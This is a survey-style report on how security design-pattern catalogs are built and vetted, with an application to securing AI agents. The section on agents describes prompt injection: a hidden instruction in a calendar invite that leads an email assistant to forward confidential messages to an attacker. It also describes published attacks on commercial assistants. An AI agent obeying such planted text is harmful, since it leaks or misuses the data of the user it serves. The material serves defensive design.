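# Building a shared catalog of safe design patterns for agentic AI systems

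## Patterns, catalogs and AI agents

A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, with a description of the situations it suits and the consequences of using it. The idea began in architecture and spread to programming. Writers on computer security adopted it in 1997. A security pattern is a design pattern that addresses a security problem. A pattern catalog collects patterns in one format so that designers can find and compare them. AI agents are systems in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. Their builders are now writing catalogs too, so that a team building an email assistant, for example, does not have to rediscover what another team learned from an attack.

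In *The Environmental Pattern Language* (1968), the architect Christopher Alexander observed that experienced designers, such as those who design hospitals, keep a personal stock of solutions, reuse them with small changes and know how they fit together. Because the stock is private, nobody else can criticize it, and the solutions do not improve systematically over time. Alexander proposed a public stock, run much like an academic journal. Anyone could submit a pattern, and anyone could challenge one with a critical paper or a report of empirical tests. He also wanted rules for combining the patterns, covering how they depend on one another and in what order to apply them. A catalog with such rules is called a pattern language.

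*A Pattern Language*, the 1977 book that Alexander wrote with Sara Ishikawa, Murray Silverstein and others, contains 253 patterns for things ranging in scale from regions to doorknobs. Alexander and his coauthors called each pattern a hypothesis and used asterisks to show how much faith they had in it.

The software catalog that made patterns famous among programmers came out in 1994, with 23 entries for object-oriented programs (programs made of units that combine data with the operations on that data). In *A Look Back*, Gamma, Helm and colleagues (1994) explained that they had avoided techniques they had invented themselves and tried to include only designs already used in real systems. This standard of evidence differs from Alexander's empirical tests. A working system shows that the design can be built, but not that it is better than the alternatives or, for security problems, that anyone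 has ever attacked it.

### What an entry contains

Catalogs use different headings, but most entries cover context, problem, solution, known uses and consequences. A good example is the entry for privilege separation in *Secure Design Patterns* (Dougherty, Sayre and colleagues, 2009), a catalog from Carnegie Mellon University.

The context is a server program that deals with strangers over a network and needs special rights for only a few operations. The problem is that, in a naive design, the code that checks a stranger's identity at login runs with the server's full rights, so a stranger who exploits a bug in that code gains those rights.

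The solution divides the work among processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart. A privileged parent process receives the connection and starts a child process that has almost no rights and can access only an empty directory. That child handles the login and has the parent verify the credentials. If they are valid, the parent starts another child with the user's ordinary rights to do the actual work.

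For known uses, Dougherty and colleagues list sshd, a program that lets people log in to remote machines, and several other components of the OpenBSD operating system. Under consequences, they say that an attacker who takes over the login process gets no further than that process, and that reviewers can concentrate on the small amount of code that still has special rights. The drawback they give is that administrators have extra user identities to manage.

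Some templates are longer. *A Catalog of Security Patterns* (Cordeiro, Vasconcelos and Correia, 2022) uses 16 fields, including a worked example, variants and pointers to similar patterns. None is for the attacker model, a statement of what the designer assumes an attacker knows, controls and wants. *Security Patterns 2.0* (Van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen, 2018) describes this omission as a fault of security patterns in general. It notes that readers of a pattern for checking identities must work out for themselves that the pattern does little against an insider.

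### Principles, controls, checklists and lists of attacks

A principle sets a goal and leaves the means open. The principle of least privilege, for example, is that each component gets only the access its task requires. Privilege separation is one design that follows this principle. Another, also in the Carnegie Mellon catalog, leaves the decision about who may do what to the core of the operating system.

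A control is a safeguard that an organization must have, often because a standard or regulator requires it. For example, Portugal's national cybersecurity framework requires organizations to monitor their networks for possible incidents, and they need an intrusion detection system or a firewall to comply. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't explain how to build either one, so they matched the requirement with patterns for several types of each.

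A checklist item reduces a control or a good habit to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the team has switched on logging. An auditor can tick it without knowing what problem logging solves or what drawbacks it has. Cordeiro and colleagues excluded one published "pattern" on similar grounds. It advised organizations to increase monitoring after events such as layoffs, and they judged this advice to be a set of best practices rather than a pattern.

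Lists of weaknesses and attacks describe what goes wrong. MITRE ATT&CK, a public library of attack techniques, includes notes on mitigation, but its entries describe intruders' methods and don't give designers a design to use.

The line between security patterns and other security advice is not sharp. The nonprofit OWASP publishes "cheat sheets" of practical security advice for programmers, and van den Berghe and colleagues think these could count as security patterns even though they aren't called that.

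### How an agent works, and how prompt injection subverts it

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as those for reading a calendar or sending email. The model receives the user's request and a list of the tools, then produces a tool call, which is an instruction to take one action through a program interface. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

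That growing text is the weakness, because it mixes the user's words with whatever the tools have returned, and nothing reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a stranger's email as an order. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions or run a detector over its inputs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that such measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection.

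Their running example is an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose an outsider has sent the user an invitation to a meeting today, and its description contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find recent messages about a company merger and forward them to an outside address.

An unprotected assistant first reads the calendar, as it should, and receives the text of the invitation along with the day's other entries. The model mistakes the attacker's sentence for part of its task, so it searches the inbox and sends the results to the attacker. It then emails the schedule to John Doe, and the task looks complete to the user. The attacker needed only an email address, not a password or access to the user's computer. A different sentence could have made the assistant delete an important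 message, or write to a colleague in the user's name and ask for approval of something risky.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, did this to Google's Gemini assistants. Using their own accounts, they planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The instructions took effect when the user asked an everyday question about meetings or messages. Their 14 attacks included deleting calendar events, stealing emails, streaming video of the user over Zoom and opening an apartment's windows through its home automation. They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical. That percentage reflects their own scoring of harm and ease of attack, not how often such attacks occur in the wild.

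Google responded with extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter treatment of links and better detectors. But Gülen (2026), in *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*, reported that researchers at Miggo Security later used another calendar invitation to extract private calendar data from Gemini. The attack was triggered when the victim asked about their schedule. Other AI agents are vulnerable too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and one target was Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Criminals also use the technique. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing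 Emails*.

Three protections come up again and again in advice to agent builders.

- A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code or agent inside it can reach. If the calendar assistant's sandbox allowed email only to addresses inside the company, the model might still obey the outsider, but the merger messages could not leave by email.
- A human checkpoint is a point at which an agent must wait for a person to approve an action. The user would see the message to the unknown address before it went out and could stop it, provided they were not too tired or too busy to read it.
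- Privilege separation, in an agent, means splitting the system so that the part handling untrusted data cannot take consequential actions. One model might read the calendar and have no tools, while another chose the tool calls and never saw the calendar's contents.

Writers disagree about whether all three should be called patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class sandboxing and user confirmation as best practices that every agent should adopt as far as possible, and reserve the word "pattern" for six designs that separate untrusted data from control of the agent's actions. The label matters little for vetting, because all three are reusable solutions that have drawbacks and suit some contexts better than others.

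### What "vetted" can mean

Security patterns are supposed to be well-proven solutions; van den Berghe and colleagues define them that way. Yet Dougherty and colleagues included several patterns that they openly described as new and unproven. So a place in a catalog settles nothing, and anyone who wants to share safe designs for agents has to decide what the proof should be a proof of. There are at least three candidates:

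1. Does the pattern hold against attack or error? Logical arguments, tests and records of incidents all bear on this.
2. Do designers build better systems with it? This calls for a comparison between designers who have the pattern and similar designers who do not.
3. Does publishing it change what developers build? Only evidence about finished products can answer this, ideally from before and after publication.

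Whether a pattern protects a system depends on the attacker model. Suppose the calendar assistant must commit to two tool calls, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe, before it reads anything. The outsider's sentence can then no longer add a search of the inbox, but it can still change the body of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern therefore stops an attacker who wants an extra action, but the danger that an attacker misleads the boss is part of its residual risk, the harm that remains possible even when a designer applies the pattern correctly.

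A pattern can be correct and still give its readers little help. Van den Berghe and colleagues use the example of the Authenticator pattern, which rightly calls for verifying who someone is before giving them a proof of identity. The entry doesn't explain how to tie that proof to the person, how to store the information used for checking, or when to check the proof again. Two teams could both follow it in good faith and only one end up with a secure login. Similarly, an agent's designer can separate the model that reads from the model that acts, but then pass the first model's free text straight to the second, which allows an attacker's text to reach the model that acts.

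Choosing and combining patterns is also difficult. In *Growing a Pattern Language (for Security)*, a group that had gathered security patterns from many writers concluded that practitioners would find the collection useful only if it came with guidance on how to apply it. Even when a pattern is correct, its catalog entry may add nothing, because competent designers would have arrived at the same design without it.

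Even a catalog that helps everyone who consults it will not change practice if hardly anyone consults it. Van den Berghe and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of practitioners in China in which just over 20% had used a security pattern at least once in their careers. That is one survey in one country, and some respondents may have used the solutions without knowing the patterns' names. This seems to be common. Most web applications ask for a username and password and then keep the user logged in for a session. The catalogs have patterns for both, but developers evidently learned the solutions somewhere else.

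This makes evidence about practice harder to interpret. Developers may build safe systems without using a catalog, and a design may become common for other reasons. If most agents run in sandboxes two years from now, that might be because a few large vendors made the sandbox a secure default, a protection that is on unless someone turns it off. Wide adoption also does not show that a pattern is safe. A flawed entry in a widely trusted catalog would put the same flaw into many agents.

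## How software security catalogs were written and vetted

Computer security had written design advice long before it had patterns. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They include least privilege, keeping the protection mechanism small, refusing access unless a rule permits it, and checking every access to every object. Another principle, separation of privilege, requires two independent keys for a sensitive operation. Despite its name, it is closer to a human checkpoint than to privilege separation.

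A programmer who accepts least privilege still has to decide which process opens the network connection and which one reads the password file.

### The first patterns and the catalogs that followed

In *Architectural Patterns for Enabling Application Security*, Yoder and Barcalow (1997) describe seven patterns they drew from reworking a finished financial application to meet a company's security requirements. Single Access Point makes every user enter through one login routine, so there are no other entry points to guard. Check Point puts the company's security policy into one replaceable object, which verifies users, counts failed logins and chooses a response, from a warning to a locked account. During development, programmers can use a dummy version that admits everybody and put in the real one later. Limited View hides commands that a user may not run, while the alternative, Full View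 With Errors, shows them but refuses to run them.

The evidence for Single Access Point is a list of known uses, including the Unix and Windows NT logins, application login screens in general, secure web servers, and two programs Yoder had worked on. A separate list of uses outside security includes the Windows 95 login window, which has the same structure but didn't keep strangers out, because any user could override it. Yoder and Barcalow warn that a single entry point is only as secure as the steps leading up to it, but the known uses don't show which steps those are.

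The paper went to PLoP, the Pattern Languages of Programs conference. Before the conference, an experienced pattern writer, called a shepherd, helps each author revise the draft. At the conference, other pattern writers discuss the paper in a writers' workshop and suggest improvements while the author listens.

More catalogs soon appeared, adding more names for the same designs. Munawar Hafiz, Paul Adamczyk and Ralph Johnson (who wrote the 1994 software catalog with three others) later gathered the published security patterns for *Growing a Pattern Language (for Security)*. They found one pattern for checking a user's identity under five names: Authenticator, Security Provider, Authenticated Session, Authentication Enforcer and Direct Authentication. Some collections also mixed different kinds of advice. Kienzle and colleagues' *Security Patterns Repository Version 1.0*, from 2002, has 26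 patterns and 3 shorter "mini-patterns" for web applications. Some are software designs, and others are ways to run a development project.

In 2004, The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technical standards, released a guide by Bob Blakley and Craig Heath with 13 patterns. Five keep a system available when a part fails, and eight guard resources against unauthorized use. The guide was meant to be a comprehensive list of existing patterns, with every name each one had in the literature, according to *A qualitative analysis of software security patterns* (Halkidis, Chatzigeorgiou and Stephanides, 2006).

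In 2006 a working group led by Markus Schumacher published a book of 46 patterns, on subjects ranging from enterprise risk management to firewalls. It incorporated a lot of earlier work, including Yoder and Barcalow's. Different contributors drew the diagrams for different chapters in their own styles, and Hafiz and his coauthors found the diagrams hard to combine.

The Carnegie Mellon report by Dougherty and colleagues followed in 2009. They generalized from existing security practice and also added security features to general-purpose design patterns. The second method helps explain why some of their entries were admittedly unproven, since a new secure variant of an old pattern has no record of its own. In 2013, Eduardo Fernandez, who had worked on the 2006 book, published a successor to it that revised some of its patterns and brought the total to 68.

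### What "proven" meant

Security patterns are supposed to be well-proven, but the usual process for writing one required little proof. *Issues Affecting Security Design Pattern Engineering* (de Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan, 2013) lists four steps, taken from an earlier survey: the writer finds a recurring problem and its solution, writes them up in a pattern format, has the text reviewed, and publishes it. No step requires anyone to attack the solution or measure how well it works. Evaluation appears only as the last step in a separate list for people who apply patterns.

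Known uses are some evidence for a design, because a design that has spent years in software exposed to attack has had the chance to fail. But a designer would also need to know which attacks reached the software and how well the design resisted them, and Yoder and Barcalow's lists only name the systems.

Peer comment has a different weakness. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan, who were writing patterns for advanced encryption systems, point out that shepherding produces a subjective judgment of the write-up's quality, not of the solution it describes. The reviewers also came from a fairly small group. Fernandez was an author of 79 of the 274 papers on security patterns covered in a later survey.

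In 2007 Heyman and colleagues reviewed 220 published security patterns and judged only 55% to be actual patterns. According to Wiesauer and Sametinger's *A Security Design Pattern Taxonomy Based on Attack Patterns* (2009), Heyman's group classed the others as guidelines (35%) or steps in a development process (15%). The shares add up to 105%, so either some entries had two labels or one of the figures is wrong.

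Heyman and colleagues also graded the documentation. They scored each element of an entry 0 if it was absent, 1 if minimal and 2 if satisfactory, and weighted the elements, giving 19% to the problem and 14.5% to the consequences, for example. Many patterns appeared from 2001 to 2003, but their documentation was mediocre. Quality rose later as fewer patterns were published. Wiesauer and Sametinger argue that no objective line separated "minimal" from "satisfactory" and that the weights look arbitrary. They searched the literature for an objective measure of a security pattern's quality and found none.

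In *Security design patterns*, Laverdiere, Mourad and colleagues (2006) surveyed the main existing contributions and classified their flaws. They then used six sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing, to derive properties that would keep such flaws out of new patterns.

Halkidis and colleagues came closer to asking whether the patterns protect anything. They rated the Open Group's 13 patterns against three sets of criteria:

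- ten published principles for secure software, including least privilege, simplicity and defense in depth (having a second barrier behind the first);
- three common programming flaws, one of which is the buffer overflow, where input overruns the memory set aside for it;
- STRIDE, a list of six kinds of attack: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying one's own action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

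The Protected System pattern places a guard in front of a set of resources and makes every request go through it. Halkidis and colleagues reasoned that this follows least privilege but works against defense in depth, because an attacker who gets past the guard faces no other guard. They also found that none of the 13 patterns protects against repudiation. That protection requires logging or digital signatures.

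These ratings are based on descriptions and class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they connect. For the programming flaws, no pattern was rated higher than "possible", because the outcome depends on the code. For example, a guard stops a buffer overflow only if its programmer makes it check its input properly or uses a language that prevents the flaw. Halkidis and colleagues then redesigned part of an online shop on paper, adding a guard and a way to recover from failures. By their criteria, the new design was safer and somewhat less simple. They reached this conclusion by reasoning from a diagram, without building and attacking the two versions.

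### What reviews of the literature found

Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan (2018) mapped two decades of this research in *Security Patterns*. They searched four databases, as well as journals and conferences by hand, and followed up reference lists. They found 403 papers from 1997 to 2017 and kept 274 after excluding surveys and most papers from low-ranked venues. To check the search, colleagues listed 67 eligible papers from the web pages of leading researchers, and the search had found 64 of them.

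About half of the papers (52%) developed patterns, which includes writing new ones, designing templates and devising classifications. Another 35% used patterns, for example as part of a software development method. Only 8%, or 23 papers, evaluated them. Of the evaluations, 71% were qualitative, a category that covers empirical studies as well as expert opinion, and 24% were quantitative. These percentages fit a total of 21 papers better than 23. One of the quantitative papers used model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a formal model, to verify combinations of patterns.

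Most of the evaluations were favorable, but Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan warn that new patterns will have the same faults if researchers keep producing them without evaluating them.

A later review by Washizaki and colleagues, *Systematic Literature Review of Security Pattern Research* (2021), found some evaluation in 124 of 240 papers, or 51.6%. This seems to conflict with Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan's result because the two reviews counted different things. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan put each paper in a single category, so a paper that introduced a pattern and then tried it out could count as development. Washizaki and colleagues counted any evaluation a paper contained, and they left out papers that only proposed patterns.

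The breakdown by Washizaki and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the earlier study. Case studies account for 19.5% of the 240 papers and worked examples for 15%. Another 12.9% include an evaluation but state no method. Experiments account for 4.1%, about ten papers, and Washizaki and colleagues describe stricter methods such as controlled experiments as almost nonexistent. They also found that only 29.6% of the papers mention vulnerabilities or threats, so most do not identify the attacker that the pattern is meant to stop.

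The writers were more careful about form. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan found that, of 109 papers presenting new or improved patterns, 64% used the template from the *Pattern-Oriented Software Architecture* books and 8% used the one from the 1994 software catalog. A custom template, often with added fields for security, appeared in 22%, and 6% used no template. Most papers (69%) used UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, to draw the solution, while 27% used no standard notation. Most (83%) at least mentioned related patterns.

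Of 44 papers that addressed particular security objectives, half dealt with authorization (deciding what a user may do) and 36% with authentication (establishing who the user is). Privacy appeared in 14% and monitoring in 9%. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan think this imbalance is partly reasonable, since a system without access control can't keep a trustworthy log, but they wanted more work on privacy, monitoring, administration and recovery. They also called for one comprehensive, current and widely accepted catalog, because existing catalogs were incomplete and classified patterns differently.

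### The 2022 catalog, step by step

Cordeiro and colleagues set out to build that catalog and documented their method so that others could extend the catalog. They started with the 274 papers from the mapping study, searched for newer ones up to 2021, and added four books, for a total of 309 publications. Of these, 104 described at least one security pattern. The researchers did not search for patterns in industry, reasoning that organizations had not yet adopted them and would have few to offer.

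They then filtered the patterns by eight criteria, based on the properties that Laverdiere and colleagues had proposed, and rejected any pattern that failed one. They worked from the oldest pattern to the newest so that they would judge each pattern before any that relied on it. The table pairs the criteria with rejected patterns whose faults seem to match.

| Criterion | Requirement | A rejected pattern |
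|---|---|---|
| Reusability | Designers can use it in different contexts | Whitelist, which blocks unknown senders but covers only internet-connected devices |
| Compositionality | It works with other patterns without weakening their protection or its own | No example given |
| Validability | Someone can validate its implementation and use | No example given |
| Platform independence | It does not depend on one language, operating system, technology or protocol | BlockBD, which needs its authors' own reference architecture |
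| Pattern independence | It does not rely on a security pattern that failed the filter | Secure Software as a Service, which needs an apparently unpublished pattern |
| Description completeness | It has at least a name, a problem and a solution | Location-aware, which leaves the problem unclear |
| Relation to security properties | It serves a property such as confidentiality or integrity | Privacy Policy Icons, which helps users understand a policy |
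| Noncomposite | It is more than a bundle of other patterns | Secure Software Container |

None of the criteria requires anyone to have tested the pattern or used it in a real system. Validability means only that a check is possible. Cordeiro and colleagues judged compositionality by reading, although it is a strong claim about security because two protections can interfere with each other.

The filter also removed some good advice. The Whitelist pattern was judged useful but rejected because it was written for one kind of device. Strict platform independence makes a catalog shorter and longer-lasting, but it favors abstract entries, which tend to leave out details programmers need. Precise instructions for confining a program on one operating system, for example, would not pass the filter.

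After filtering the entries, the researchers removed duplicates. The Authorization pattern, for example, appeared in four publications, and they kept the best description. They then converted every entry to the template from *Pattern-Oriented Software Architecture*, adding fields for references and sources. About 36% of the entries lacked the information to complete all the required fields. The missing information was often practical, such as implementation guidelines.

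Cordeiro and colleagues published inconsistent counts. They give the number of patterns found as 295 in one place and 407 in another. They report removing 216 patterns for low quality and 113 as repeats, which would leave 78 of the 407, but they kept 106. The 295 may count only distinct patterns, since 407 minus 113 is 294, but this does not explain the final total. The totals would match if 28 patterns were counted as both low-quality and repeats, but that is hard to reconcile with their account, in which they looked for repeats only after removing the low-quality patterns.

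There are smaller discrepancies too. The catalog's four groups by stage of development add up to 105 entries, not 106. The published completion rates for five template fields, such as 68.6% for the run-time behavior field, are all possible for a catalog of 118 entries, but most are impossible for one of 106. These rates may come from an earlier draft.

The printed list has 106 names, so the final size is clear. Cordeiro and colleagues discarded between 64% and 74% of the patterns they found, depending on the starting figure. Their numbers don't show how many patterns they discarded for each reason.

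Yoder and Barcalow's Single Access Point and Check Point are both on the list, 25 years after they first appeared. Privilege separation is well documented but is not on the list, at least under that name. This is probably because the systematic search covered academic venues and a few books, whereas the Carnegie Mellon catalog that describes it was a technical report.

Cordeiro and colleagues checked the catalog against MITRE ATT&CK, a public library of attack techniques. For each of 191 techniques, they read the suggested mitigations and looked for a pattern that would mitigate or detect the attack. They found one for 175 techniques, or 92%. They argue that the other 16 are either beyond an organization's control or better left unaddressed, and conclude that the catalog is complete for the attacks that matter.

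This checks coverage. If the advice for a technique is to filter network traffic and the catalog contains a firewall pattern, the technique counts as covered, even if a team following that pattern would build a firewall that fails to stop the attack. The people who made the catalog also did the matching. They chose not to evaluate the patterns individually because they believed earlier research had already shown the benefits.

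Matching the patterns to Portugal's cybersecurity framework revealed a gap that the ATT&CK check did not. Ninety-four different patterns matched the framework's objective of protecting systems and 32 matched detecting incidents, but only 8 matched responding to incidents and one matched recovering from them.

### From categories to a pattern language

Users need help finding the right pattern in a catalog of 106. Cordeiro and colleagues sorted theirs by stage of development and by security property, using a scheme that an earlier comparison of 29 schemes had rated the most complete. Access control has by far the most patterns, with 60. An organization that wants access control at the level of the surrounding system, rather than inside the application, can narrow these to 19 but then has no advice on which to use.

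Hafiz, Adamczyk and Johnson ran into this problem a decade earlier. They collected 174 published patterns, merged them into 96, and tried several ways of sorting them. Confidentiality, integrity and availability made poor categories because most patterns serve more than one. They also tried a table of stakeholders and viewpoints borrowed from business planning, but 16 patterns didn't fit into any one cell and most of the others fell in one column. The best scheme was a tree that divided patterns first by where they apply (the core of a system, its perimeter or the outside) and then by the STRIDE attack they counter. The tree kept general patterns near the root.

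Patterns in the same category of this tree deal with similar problems, but some are alternatives, some refine others, and some make sense only after another is in place. Hafiz and his coauthors concluded that sorting patterns helps people look them up but does not help them choose. They turned to Alexander's idea of a pattern language and drew the relationships between patterns as arrows, with general patterns at the top and specific ones below. Each arrow has a short note on what the next pattern adds.

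The group of patterns against privilege escalation (an attacker gaining more rights than they should have) shows how this works. The designer starts with Compartmentalization, which divides the application into parts, and then uses Distributed Responsibility to check that no part does too much. The designer may repeat these steps if the check leads to another division. Next comes Execution Domain, which limits the resources that each process can reach. If the application has stricter needs, the designer goes on to patterns that control how processes start, how the program creates objects, and how it uses memory. An arrow also leads to chroot Jail, a specific form of Server Sandbox that confines a process to one part of the file system.

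The diagram also marks patterns that are alternatives to each other, such as three designs for keeping a service running when a component fails, and Yoder and Barcalow's two ways to treat forbidden commands. Knowing that patterns are alternatives saves a designer from applying them together, but as Hafiz and his coauthors acknowledge, the designer still has to read the entries to choose between them.

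Most of the original entries did not say which patterns should come before or after them, so the three men drew the diagram's arrows using their own expert judgment of how designers would typically apply the patterns. They call the full diagram large and intimidating, and recommend learning it in pieces. They also concluded that a single pattern language for all of software is unlikely, since security is only a small part of design and its language was already too big to grasp easily.

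When they described the language in 2011, no large project had used it, no teacher had taught with it, and only a few security experts had reviewed it. They expected that using it would reveal missing patterns and wrong connections.

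## Experiments on whether security patterns help designers

Reading a catalog entry closely, as Halkidis's and Cordeiro's groups did, can show whether its advice is sound. Finding out what happens when designers who aren't security specialists try to follow that advice takes a controlled experiment in which only some of the designers have the patterns. Few evaluations exist, and only a small share of them are experiments of this kind, most of which use students. Shostack, Smith and colleagues described a similar gap in secure development generally, where there is little data on how much existing principles, architectures and methods improve the resulting systems.

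### The banking experiment

Writers on security patterns often claim that patterns help designers without much security expertise. *Do security patterns really help designers?* (Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen, 2015) tested this claim with 32 teams of master's students in a software architecture course. Each team worked on the design of a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and the others without. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups in the security of their designs or in their productivity. The teams nevertheless preferred working with patterns.

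Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen reported that they could not detect a difference in security between designs made with and without patterns, and with 32 teams they could easily have missed one. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) overstated this result in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, summarizing it as showing that designers with patterns did not produce a more secure design.

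Each team counts once, however many students are in it, so an even split would give 16 teams in each group. Suppose patterns raise a team's security score by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from team to team). The typical team with patterns would then do better than about 69% of the teams without them, which is a worthwhile gain. By the usual calculation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experiment of this size would detect that gain only about 28% of the time. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 128 teams in total.

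With 32 teams, the chance of detecting a gain gets close to 80% only if the gain is a full standard deviation, which would put the typical team with patterns above 84% of the teams without them. The banking experiment is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one and doesn't rule out moderate harm.

### Ordinary software patterns have the same problem

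The evidence for general software patterns is not much better, even though they are far better known. For *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?*, Zhang and Budgen (2012) searched the literature through 2009 for studies of the 23 patterns in the 1994 catalog. Of the 611 candidate papers they found, only 10 met their criteria, describing 11 experiments. They also included seven less rigorous reports of experience with patterns.

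They found no firm support for any of the general claims made about patterns. They did find some support for the idea that patterns help programmers understand and change existing software during maintenance, and some qualitative signs that patterns do not help novices learn about design. In a later article, *Design patterns*, Budgen (2013) added two follow-on surveys and again found only limited evidence that these patterns transfer design knowledge or lead to better designs. In *How have we evaluated software pattern application?*, Riaz, Breaux and Williams (2015) likewise contrasted the many published patterns with the limited evidence that they help people solve problems.

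The maintenance finding raises the possibility that patterns help mostly when somebody changes a system later. The banking experiment ended with the first design, so it would have missed that benefit.

### Experiments with favorable results

Abramov, Sturm and Shoval (2012), in *Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)*, tested patterns on the narrower problem of specifying who may see or change what in a database. Some participants used the pattern-based method, while others wrote the rules directly in SQL, the standard database language, and in Oracle's VPD, a feature that restricts which rows a user can reach. Participants who used patterns specified access rights more accurately for tables, columns and individual rows. They also finished sooner than those who used SQL, and found their method clearer and easier to use.

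However, that method is much more than a catalog. It guides the designer, enforces the organization's access policy, checks that the design complies with it and generates the database structure. Any of these could have produced the improvement, and a team that only reads a pattern gets none of them. Abramov, Sturm and Shoval suggested that patterns in general might have similar benefits, but said this needed further study.

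*Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns* (Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues, 2016) also found that students mitigated threats better, on average, with patterns than with "tactics". A tactic is a general design move, such as limiting access, that leaves the designer to work out the structure, while a pattern describes the parts and how they fit together. In the experiment, 40 undergraduates analyzed and modified a simple design for a tsunami alert system. Students using patterns averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale for how well they mitigated the threats, and those using tactics averaged 1.9.

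That is a big gap, although 3.0 is only the middle of the scale. The patterns may not account for all of it, because the study compared two complete methods, and the pattern method also included misuse activities, a technique for finding how someone could abuse each step in using a system. And because the comparison was with tactics, we don't know how students with patterns would compare with students who had no advice. One of the researchers was Eduardo Fernandez, the most prolific writer of security patterns, which is another reason for somebody else to replicate the study.

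Pedraza-García and colleagues noted that their result contradicted earlier results with professionals. They probably meant their own group's work from two years earlier. In *An exploratory comparison of security patterns and tactics to harden systems*, Noël, Pedraza-García and colleagues (2014) gave a tsunami warning problem to practicing developers and graduate students, with novices and experts in both groups. They trained everyone in both patterns and tactics, then measured the share of threats each person dealt with effectively and the time this took. They expected patterns to improve the novices' designs and tactics to speed up the experts. In the preliminary results, the experts were better than the novices at identifying threats but no better at mitigating them.

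The best-replicated work concerns security requirements, which come before design. For example, a requirement that hospital staff can view a patient's discharge instructions implies at least two unwritten security requirements, that only the right people should see the instructions and that the system should record who looked at them. In *Identifying the Implied*, Riaz, King and colleagues tested a process that uses machine learning to find such implications in each sentence and suggests fill-in templates for the missing requirements. One group of students received the suggested templates and the other received none.

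The original experiment, in 2013, involved 50 graduate students at North Carolina State University. The researchers repeated it at the University of Trento, again at North Carolina State, and at the University of Costa Rica, for a total of 205 participants. They compared the students' answers with a reference list of correct requirements. On average, students with templates found 84% more of the listed requirements than students without them. The advantage in coverage and efficiency was statistically significant in two of the three replications. Students with templates still missed a number of requirements.

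Four experiments in three countries make this much stronger evidence than any single classroom study. But software selected the templates, and a student who had to search a catalog for the right one might do worse. Riaz and colleagues also overstated how well their result fits earlier work. They wrote that, apart from Zhang and Budgen, all experiments had shown that patterns, catalogs and similar aids improve novices' performance, but the banking experiment they had just cited did not show that.

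### Is poor documentation to blame?

One explanation for the mixed results is that the patterns are good but hard to find and use. Yskout's doctoral thesis, *Connecting Security Requirements and Software Architecture with Patterns*, concludes that enough security patterns already exist for building secure software, but they need to be better organized.

Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen (2012), in *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?*, tested whether adding annotations to the entries helps, as many researchers had proposed. In their experiment, 90 master's students used security patterns to strengthen a software architecture. Annotations reduced the number of alternatives that students had to consider before choosing a pattern, which is useful only if the right pattern is still among them. But the students took just as long to choose, perhaps because they read the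 remaining entries more carefully, or perhaps because most of the time goes into understanding the design problem, which annotations don't shorten.

Labunets and colleagues made a starker comparison between two catalogs of threats and security controls. The comparison bears on the same question of whether organization matters, although neither is a pattern catalog. One, written for air traffic management, listed 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages and linked each threat to the relevant controls. The other, a general German catalog, listed 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. The task was to find the threats to a remotely operated airport control tower and choose controls against them.

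Eighteen master's students worked in pairs. The researchers randomly gave five pairs the short catalog and four pairs the long one. Independent industry experts then graded the work from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Users of the short catalog averaged 3.33 for threats and 3.27 for controls, while users of the long catalog averaged 3.08 for threats and 3.58 for controls. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the students considered the short catalog more useful.

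Labunets and colleagues went further than most by also running an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. Given enough data, such a test can show that two catalogs are about equally good, which an ordinary test that finds no difference can't do. Their margin was 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The results fell just short of the customary 5% level, with p-values of 0.06 for threats and 0.09 for controls. (Here a p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the catalogs differed by at least the margin.) So the experiment showed neither that one catalog is better nor that they are equivalent. Even a successful test would have allowed for a difference of nearly 0.7 points. Their suggestion that trainees could pick either catalog without affecting the quality of their work is therefore premature.

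Designers may also find the right entry and then misread it. In *Automated Reusable Tests for Mitigating Secure Pattern Interpretation Errors*, Cunha and Pombo (2023) asked 70 junior programmers with bachelor's degrees to implement three patterns from the Carnegie Mellon catalog. One was Secure Factory, which keeps the security rules for creating an object separate from what the object does. In the exercise, a program had to return a user's full profile to that user and only the public parts to anyone else.

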